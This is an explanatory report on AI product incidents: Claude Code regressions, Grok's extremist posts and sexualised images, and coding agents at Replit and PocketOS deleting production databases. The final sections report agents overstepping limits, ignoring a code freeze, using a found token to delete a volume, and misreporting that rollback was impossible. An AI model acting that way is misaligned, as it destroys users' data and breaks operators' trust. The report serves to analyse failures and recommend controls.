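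Engineers had great trouble reproducing this fault. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations had just run and whether debugging tools were on. They confirmed it on Haiku 3.5, a small model, and found user complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact search, which by then took little extra time.

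### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 faults were in the harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its context, tools and settings. They did not affect customers who called the models directly from their own programs.

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an "effort" setting controls how much. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set Claude Code's default effort to high. Some users then waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, after internal tests showed that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. The company later called this deliberate change "the wrong tradeoff".

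Anthropic did announce the change to medium effort. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces release notes that recommend medium effort for most tasks, and Claude Code displayed a dialog about it. Some people missed both. One user wrote on the forum Hacker News that he learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day's work. Anthropic then made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium.

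In the postmortem, Anthropic dates the reversal to 7 April, but its *Changelog* (2026) shows that the release of that day restored high effort only for Team and Enterprise plans and for people who paid by use or came through a cloud platform. Anthropic's digest for 20–24 April lists the return to high effort on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. The release that made this change came out on 22 April, according to claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026), two days after all three issues had supposedly been resolved.

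The caching bug began as an attempt to save users money and time. With each new message, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's servers cache recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. Returning to a long conversation is then expensive because the servers have to process all of it again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens.

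On 26 March Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to make the first new message cheaper in a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to remove the session's old reasoning once, then keep all later reasoning as before. Instead, it removed reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. The model still had a record of what it had done to the user's files, but less and less of why. Users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices of tool.

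Each removal also stopped the servers from reusing the cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their usage allowances unusually fast. But VentureBeat reports that on the same day, 26 March, Anthropic also tightened its usage limits at peak hours and expected about 7% of users to hit a limit they would not have hit before. A subscriber who ran out early could not easily tell which change was responsible.

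Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) disagrees in a blog note that shares the postmortem's title, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. He had 11 such sessions open when he wrote it, and estimated that he spent more time on them than on new ones.

The last fault resembles the one at the fictional pharmacy, which also began with a request for shorter answers. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a sentence to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic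 removed the sentence on 20 April.

### Why Anthropic was slow to find the faults

Users began to complain in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. In 2026, it began looking into reports in early March and found the last cause on 20 April, four days after that fault began.

The faults were hard to diagnose partly because they overlapped. All three server faults were active between 25 August and 2 September 2025, and each caused different symptoms on different models and platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with a routine-looking change to load balancing made that day. The Claude Code faults also affected different users at different times. In both episodes, the reports together looked like random variation, and no single cause explained them all.

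Complaints are also an unreliable signal. Willison noted in 2025 that people often say a model has got worse when it hasn't. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) suggests that one reason is that users get used to a tool that once impressed them and notice its flaws more. Complaints can also increase because there are more users, and Anthropic's user base was growing fast in early 2026. A company that reacted to every wave of complaints would spend much of its time looking for faults that did not exist.

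Reading the affected conversations would help engineers tell real faults from imagined ones, but Anthropic restricts when they may do so, especially if the user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. The company says this protected privacy but also kept engineers from the examples they needed in 2025. The restriction seems worth keeping, because people put confidential code and personal matters into these conversations, but it makes voluntary reports much more useful. In April 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, asked a dissatisfied user to run the program's bug-report command and post the resulting identifier, so that his team could check whether there was a fault or the behaviour was "within variance". Another user replied with a list of identifiers.

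In 2026 many staff used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features rather than the version customers had. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change in how the program displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug had also passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Most tests presumably don't leave a session idle for an hour before continuing.

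Another reason the evaluations missed the decline in 2025 is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The routing fault was also too rare to show up in the scores. If a model normally scored 70% on an evaluation with one request per task, and 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all of those failed, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points.

### Why a 3-point drop looks like noise

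Even a larger drop can be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a team tests the old version of a product on 500 tasks and the new version on another 500, and both pass about 70%. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays by luck, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) for each run, or about 2.0 points. Luck affects both runs, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.9 points. If the two versions were equally good, their scores would still differ by 3 points or more about 30% of the time. A team that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point drop, at the usual 5% significance level, would need roughly 3,700 tasks for each version.

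A paired test needs far fewer. The team gives both versions the same 500 tasks and looks at the ones where the result changed. The numbers might be as follows:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 325 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 140 |

The score has again fallen by 3 points, from 70% to 67%. But 465 of the tasks were easy enough or hard enough that both versions got the same result, so they add no noise to the comparison. The other 35 split 25 to 10 against the new version. If the change had been harmless, these tasks would have been about equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The standard error of the difference is now about 1.2 points.

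Pairing helps less if the model's results vary a lot from run to run. If 60 tasks had got worse and 45 had got better, the score would still have fallen by 3 points, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The team would then have to run each task several times and compare the averages.

Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks its decisive evaluation contained, whether it paired them, or whether the 3% drop is in percentage points. Running a broad set of evaluations also risks a false alarm, though a drop for both models makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing one sentence from a prompt is a small change, so it was reasonable to act without firmer proof.

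Users made statistical mistakes too. BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models invent facts, announced on 12 April 2026 that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. In a rebuttal reported by VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen about two points, mostly because of one invented answer that BridgeMind had not retested.

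### What the AMD audit found

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, posted a more substantial complaint on GitHub on 2 April 2026. Her team had analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

The analysis showed the model moving from researching a problem to editing files straight away. Claw Times reports that the average number of times it read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. The team also ran a script to detect when the model gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The script found no cases before 8 March and about ten a day for the rest of the month. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* also describes this rise.

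Cherny thanked Laurenzo for the depth of the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. In February, Claude Code stopped showing users the model's reasoning by default. Cherny explained that locally stored logs would therefore lack the reasoning even though the model was still doing it. This weakens the report's estimate that the depth of reasoning had fallen by about two-thirds, but it doesn't affect the counts of file reads and edits, which are probably the report's best evidence. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out that Claude generated the report, which is another reason for caution.

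InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes. The timing matches less well. The lower default effort fits the jump after 8 March, but the caching bug came too late to explain most of it. Laurenzo also dated the start of the decline to February, before any of the three faults. Cherny mentioned another change, on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 began adjusting the length of its reasoning. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list it as a cause. A Hacker News commenter who claimed to have written the report said the decline persisted with effort at maximum and this feature switched off. If so, part of what AMD saw remains unexplained.

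Other evidence from users is harder to assess. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but gives few details of the method. She also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These tests show a persistent weakness but little decline. InfoQ repeats a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after 20 April. That may be true, but the phrase the user quotes, "short and concise", is not the word limit that Anthropic had removed.

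Despite the mixed quality of the evidence, Anthropic credits users, especially those who sent feedback from inside the program or posted reproducible examples, with making it possible to find and fix the faults of 2026. AMD's engineers had an advantage over Anthropic's because they could read their own sessions in full. Claude Code deletes these session logs after a few weeks by default, so a team that wants to document a slow decline has to change that setting beforehand. Users are also less likely to notice faults in automated work. One Reddit user wrote that a person at the keyboard sees a drop in quality and corrects it, but in an automated pipeline the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

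### Fifty days to an explanation

Anthropic published its 2026 postmortem 50 days after the first of the three changes, and many users thought it had spent the time denying the problem. Some said it had "gaslit" them. Dave Kennedy, head of TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but told Nolan that "a month to get this out is crummy".

The company's statements in April support part of this complaint. On 11 April, the day after Anthropic fixed the caching bug, its engineer Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about falling quality. The changelog for the release containing the fix lists dozens of fixes, but none that clearly describes this one. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 14 April that the company declined to answer specific questions on the record. Two days later, when Axios asked about the complaints,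 Anthropic referred it to a 6 March post about changing the effort setting. So for 13 days after the fix, users who had struggled with a forgetful model could reasonably conclude that they had chosen the wrong setting or written bad prompts.

Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and told Nolan that its postmortem fully documented the causes. It has a fair defence on the default effort, which it announced from the start. The criticism that it stayed silent is much stronger for the caching bug.

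LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, who called the postmortem constructive but wanted notices during the incident, even before anyone knew the cause. Anthropic came closer to this in 2025, when it posted updates on 9 and 12 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), before publishing the full postmortem. The first update, which covered two of the faults, still came five weeks after the routing fault began.

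Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The company denied in both years that it lowers the quality of its models because of demand, and none of the six faults is evidence that it did. But lower effort uses less computing power, and Anthropic told Nolan in April 2026 that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Outsiders can't tell whether demand influenced the choice of default effort level.

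### What the promises of 2025 could have caught

In September 2025 Anthropic promised evaluations that were better at telling working software from broken software, continuous quality tests on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating user reports without compromising privacy. It had also added a test for stray characters, which was useless against the later faults. The three broader promises could have helped to varying degrees:

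| Promise in 2025 | Lower default effort | Caching bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive evaluations | No, because Anthropic already knew of the loss and accepted it | Only if a test left a session idle for an hour | Yes, as a broader set of tests later showed |
| Continuous tests on live systems | They could have measured the loss again | Only if they used the public version of Claude Code and included a long pause | Yes, if they used Claude Code and its real system prompt |
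| Better tools for user reports | They might have shown sooner how many users objected | Yes, and probably the best chance of the three | Perhaps, though the fault lasted only four days |

The 2025 measures addressed faults in the servers. A test that calls the model directly doesn't pass through Claude Code, so it could have run all day in March 2026 and found nothing wrong. Anthropic may therefore have kept its promises and still missed the new faults. But "more sensitive evaluations" should have covered the length limit, and the tests Anthropic ran before releasing it were too narrow.

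Lowering the default effort was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic had relevant evidence before the release but gave it too little weight, as OpenAI did when it launched its flattering GPT-4o update. Better measurement would not have settled how much quality users would give up for speed.

Anthropic's promises of April 2026 fit the later faults more closely. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a trial period and a staged rollout that starts with a small share of users. Anthropic also created an account on X to explain product decisions.

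Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes and the other code needed to understand them, it found the caching bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes to show the model.

A staged rollout would catch a similar bug only if someone compared the right metrics for users with and without the change. Average task success might barely move if few sessions had been idle for an hour. The cache miss rate for resumed sessions should have risen sharply, and a server can measure it without anyone reading a conversation. Anthropic says it manages its cache use carefully, but doesn't explain why this increase did not lead it to the bug sooner.

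## Grok's harmful outputs in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, an edit to the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did far more visible damage than the word limit in Claude Code. People can talk to Grok in private chats, where a bad answer normally reaches one person, but Grok also replies publicly to users who mention its account on X, Musk's social network.

Grok had three serious public failures between May 2025 and January 2026. xAI made promises after the first two, and readers can check those promises against what happened next.

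### The prompt edit of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's account on X. The account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white people there, in its conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and "core values".

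xAI gave the time of the change but not the time at which it restored the prompt, so the length of the incident is unclear. It did not mention taking the account offline. Nor did it name the person responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Grok told users that its instructions were to treat the claim as real and raise it even when they had asked about something else. That may be accurate, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* cautions that a chatbot is an unreliable witness. Around the same time Grok also questioned how many people had died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was to blame.

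xAI made three promises:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
2. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review. xAI already had a review process, and the editor had got around it.
3. It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

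This was the second such explanation in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. A blameless review in February would have included the question of why one person could change the prompt alone. Whether or not xAI considered that question, it hadn't fixed the problem by May.

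### Old instructions return in July 2025

The next incident began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code "upstream" of Grok's account on X. The update brought back outdated instructions on how to interpret users' posts, and Grok began to draw on those posts even when they were extremist. It praised Adolf Hitler and repeated conspiracy theories and antisemitic tropes, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* describes.

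The faulty code ran for 16 hours, until about 3 pm the next day. xAI then paused Grok's public replies but left private chat running, which was reasonable if the fault affected only the account on X. It also started deleting posts and said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

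The explanation changed over the following days. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users, which left it open to manipulation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI later blamed the old instructions, removed them, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt. But Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes a 12 July post in which Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model.

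All three explanations could be partly true. An instruction to follow users' posts does more harm in a compliant model, especially one that learned from bad material. But each problem needs a different fix, so deleting old code would not fix the training data. To its credit, xAI apologised and gave a start time, a duration and a cause within days, much faster than Anthropic explained its regressions.

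The promises xAI made in May were only partly effective. xAI had published its prompts, but the old instructions came in through other code, so someone who read only the published prompt might not have seen them. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the July update. Its May promise about review concerned employees editing the prompt, and xAI may have kept it in that narrow sense.

The round-the-clock monitoring clearly failed, because a fault that started at 11 pm lasted until the following afternoon. The monitoring team may not have existed yet, or it may have lacked the authority to switch the account off. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) relays a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours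 a week, though the monitoring team could have been a separate group.

### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025 X added a feature that let users ask Grok to edit pictures, including photos that other people had posted. Users soon found that Grok would undress the people in the pictures. The New York Times counted 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. That is about 140 sexualised images a minute. Vergnolle cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women.

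These figures suggest that undressing people was one of the main uses of the feature, although they measure different things and not every sexualised image is illegal.

X introduced its containment measures in steps, none of which took Grok's image tool offline altogether. At the start of January, X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). It then restricted the tool to paying subscribers. Popular AI points out that a paywall limits who can ask for an edit but not which edits the tool allows (*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). In mid-January, about three weeks after the launch, X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual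 imagery risk*, 2026).

A group of US attorneys general thought in January that the measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* reports that a European Commission official was not convinced. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images after users said the subjects did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results in late 2026. If a safeguard works only some of the time, a user can try again, as Microsoft's red teamers do.

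Monitoring seems unlikely to have been the weak point this time. A random sample of 20 of the images would have included, on average, about eight sexualised pictures of women. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that Musk first responded by laughing at such images and praised the growth in X's users. In July xAI had also claimed to check Grok's text for hate speech before posting it, so the company was already familiar with the idea of filtering outputs before publication.

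### Why a system prompt needs the controls of production code

A change to a system prompt affects every conversation at once, though the prompt can look like a minor setting because it is written in ordinary language and takes seconds to change. Software companies have long had controls for production code, the code their customers are using, and most of these work for prompts too.

The simplest safeguard is a version history that records who changed what and when, which makes a rollback possible. It should cover all the text the model receives, because in July 2025 other code added instructions that a record of the main prompt alone would have missed.

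A second reviewer should approve each prompt change, and the servers should refuse to load a prompt without a recorded approval, because a written rule wasn't enough in May 2025. The process also needs an emergency route, since a quick prompt edit can help contain an incident, as when OpenAI tried to curb ChatGPT's flattery. Such an edit can go live at once if other staff are alerted and it is reviewed afterwards.

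Before release, the team can compare the old and new prompts in a paired test. For a bot that replies in public, the test should include everyday questions and replies to extremist posts. A staged rollout then limits the harm from any problems the tests miss. If the July update had applied to only 1% of Grok's replies for 16 hours, it would have produced about as many bad posts as ten minutes at full scale.

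The last control is an alarm on the output. Suppose one reply in 10,000 normally mentions a certain topic, and a bad edit raises this to one in 50. If the alarm is set to go off at five mentions in a batch of 1,000 replies, and replies are independent, chance alone will trigger it less than once in ten million batches. After the bad edit, it would take about 250 replies to reach five mentions. News events would also trigger the alarm, so it should alert a person rather than shut down the bot.

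These controls would have helped to different degrees in the three incidents:

| Control | Prompt edit, May 2025 | Old instructions, July 2025 | Sexualised images, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Would not prevent it, but would speed up the repair | Would help to find the cause if it covered the complete text | No help |
| Second reviewer | Would stop it if the servers enforced approval | Might stop it if the reviewer saw the complete text | Would stop it only if the reviewer could block the feature |
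| Tests before release | Would probably stop it, unless the editor could skip them | Would stop it if they included extremist posts | Would reveal the harm, but someone would have to act on it |
| Staged rollout | Fewer bad posts | Fewer bad posts | Fewer victims, if the company paused to look |
| Alarm on output | Early warning | Probably a warning well before 16 hours | Early warning of something already obvious |

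Publishing prompts is a useful addition, but it mostly lets outsiders criticise a change after users have already received it.

### Accident or product decision

According to xAI, nobody at the company intended the July posts, and the person who edited the prompt in May broke company rules. Change control suits such cases because it catches differences between what a company wants to release and what it releases. It helps much less when the company wants the feature. In January, for example, Grok was editing photos at users' request, as xAI had built it to do.

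The harm was foreseeable. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, had already fined an AI "nudification" site over its age checks when it opened an investigation into X. US courts now have to consider whether xAI foresaw the harm and accepted it. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that Musk and his colleagues removed standard protections to win users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", as quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The states also cite safety instructions that told Grok to presume good faith and that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply a minor, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired article. If the summary is right, a second reviewer would have had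 an obvious reason to object to the instruction about those words. No court has ruled on these allegations.

xAI, now owned by SpaceX, blames the users. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes the company's statement that they deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company says it tightened its protections promptly and keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics. Users do bear some responsibility, because they chose to make these images and some of them committed serious crimes. In July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accused of making child abuse material with Grok. It also reports such material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, though the center says more than 90% of the reports lack the information it needs to act.

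However, circumvention is a poor explanation for the scale of the problem. Harrison Dupré describes users simply asking Grok to undress people, and it seems unlikely that determined rule-breakers produced 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as R-rated films do, but not of real ones, with variations between regions. That rule is defensible, though a model may not reliably distinguish invented faces from real ones. When editing photos that people had posted of themselves, Grok could have treated the person as real by default.

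Musk has also said that the UK wants to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). This objection is stronger against blocking all of X than against rules on intimate images made without consent. Ofcom calls blocking a significant intervention and would need a court order to impose it.

### Where the regulators' cases stand

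In September 2025, before the images appeared, the European Commission sent X questions that covered Grok's antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million for other matters, including deceptive design and withholding data from researchers.

The UK acted first. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until the 9th to reply and opened a formal investigation on the 12th. Within days, X announced its limit on using Grok to undress real people in images, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributes the change to pressure from European regulators. That early pressure has probably protected more people so far than the formal cases have.

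Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before it made a significant change to its service, roughly the legal counterpart of testing before release. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers images that users share on X but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI.

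Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok in February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It had found that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed this immediately. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with an update due before the end of the year. Ofcom must still issue a provisional decision and hear X's response before it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

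The Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The case covers whether X sent the Commission a risk report before deploying Grok's functions, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is legally part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in those reports. The case was still unresolved on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on nudification apps took effect. Malaysia and Indonesia also acted against Grok, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*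 (2026).

In the United States, California began an investigation in January, and Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering a lawsuit.

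Both states rely on consumer protection law, so their cases depend heavily on what the companies told the public about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement as a separate violation. Both states are also seeking court orders against the alleged violations. Popular AI notes that the wording of such an order would determine what the companies have to change and how much freedom their engineers have in choosing a fix.

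## Replit's coding agent and the deleted database

Grok did its damage by publishing words and pictures, but an agent can also run commands, so a business that uses one has to consider what it might do to the company's own systems. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database (the live data) of an app that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. Replit's customers build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice called "vibe coding".

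### The deletion and the recovery

Lemkin liked the product at first. Three and a half days into one project, he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly subscription and didn't mind, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

At the time, Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app, and the agent could change it directly. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, later admitted it hadn't realised this. Lemkin had given the agent written instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show him every proposed change first. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software.

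The agent ran some queries that returned nothing, then ran `npm run db:push`, which typically makes a database's structure match the app's code. Tianzhou (2026) writes in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* that the command dropped every table. Lemkin reported the loss on 18 July.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide covered rollbacks that included database changes. The agent, however, had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. On 19 July Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it. On 20 July, by his account, the agent broke another freeze seconds after he complained publicly that nobody could enforce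 one.

Much of this story rests on one side's word:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| An agent working in development deleted production data | Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad |
| One database held both test and live data | Lemkin and Replit |
| The agent broke a freeze and written instructions | Lemkin, with screenshots; Masad acknowledged the "code freeze" complaint in general terms |
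| Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters | Lemkin only |
| The database held records on 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies | Lemkin and a message from the agent |
| The rollback restored the data | Lemkin; Masad said that Replit had backups and a one-click restore |
| The agent "panicked" | The agent's message only |

It is also unclear what the eleven warnings were about. SaaStr connects them with the freeze, but in The Register's account Lemkin mentions them after describing how the agent had invented a database of 4,000 fictional people. The size of the loss is open to interpretation too. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that, according to Lemkin, the data was real but the app was a demo, and that he lost about 100 hours of work in the incident.

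The agent's explanation that it deleted the database in a "panic" is the weakest part of the record. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, so it may not match what produced the command. The same agent had also just been wrong about the rollback. NDTV reported that Masad promised a refund and a postmortem. A postmortem based on Replit's own logs would be much better evidence of the cause.

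### Why an instruction is not a permission

Lemkin's directive was an instruction, which is text that the model reads along with the rest of the conversation and that makes some actions less likely. A permission is a rule that another system enforces. If the agent's database account doesn't have permission to drop a table, the database rejects the command, whatever the model has concluded.

The difference grows with use because small chances of failure add up, as they do with repeated attacks. An agent that follows a "no changes" instruction 99.9% of the time when its task gives it a reason to make changes will probably break the instruction at least once in 1,000 such cases. Repeating the instruction in capitals may raise that rate, but Lemkin had no way to measure by how much.

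Permissions can fail too, usually because someone grants too much access or leaves a key where the agent can find it. Both happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token (a password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

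The agent had instructions to avoid destructive actions in both PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's system prompt. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". When he asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is plausible, but it should be treated with the same caution as the Replit agent's account of its "panic".

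Car rental firms opened on Saturday without records of the customers arriving to collect vehicles. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

This case is better documented than Replit's because Railway, the hosting company, published its own review. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* confirms the command, the token and the immediate deletion. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older API that the agent used did not. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

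Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, says every Railway token has complete power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one project or even one environment, but concedes the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. They may both be partly right. A token limited to staging would have protected the production data, but the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens only restrict where a token works. He mentions none that would let a token change domains but not delete storage.

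### Five controls and which ones were missing

| Control | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and production systems | Missing | Present, but the token worked in both |
| Narrow credentials | Missing | Missing |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Only as a written instruction | Missing from the interface that the agent used |
| Tested backups | A working backup, which Lemkin believed did not exist | Recent backups seemed to vanish with the data, but Railway recovered it |
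| Stop switch | Missing | Probably useless against a nine-second deletion |

Separate databases would have prevented Lemkin's loss, provided the agent had no credentials for the live one. For PocketOS, the easiest precaution was probably to search every file the agent could read for stored tokens and remove them. A business can do that before deploying an agent, regardless of what safeguards its suppliers provide.

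An approval step has to be one that the agent can't complete alone. Crane suggests confirming by text message or email, among other options. He would also accept typing the volume's name, but an agent that controls the keyboard could probably do that itself. Approval requests should be rare, or people will stop reading them, as they may with Atlas's confirmations. Railway's 48-hour delay avoids this problem by making the deletion reversible, although someone has to notice the loss in that time. Neither the delay nor a backup can undo an email or a payment that has already been sent.

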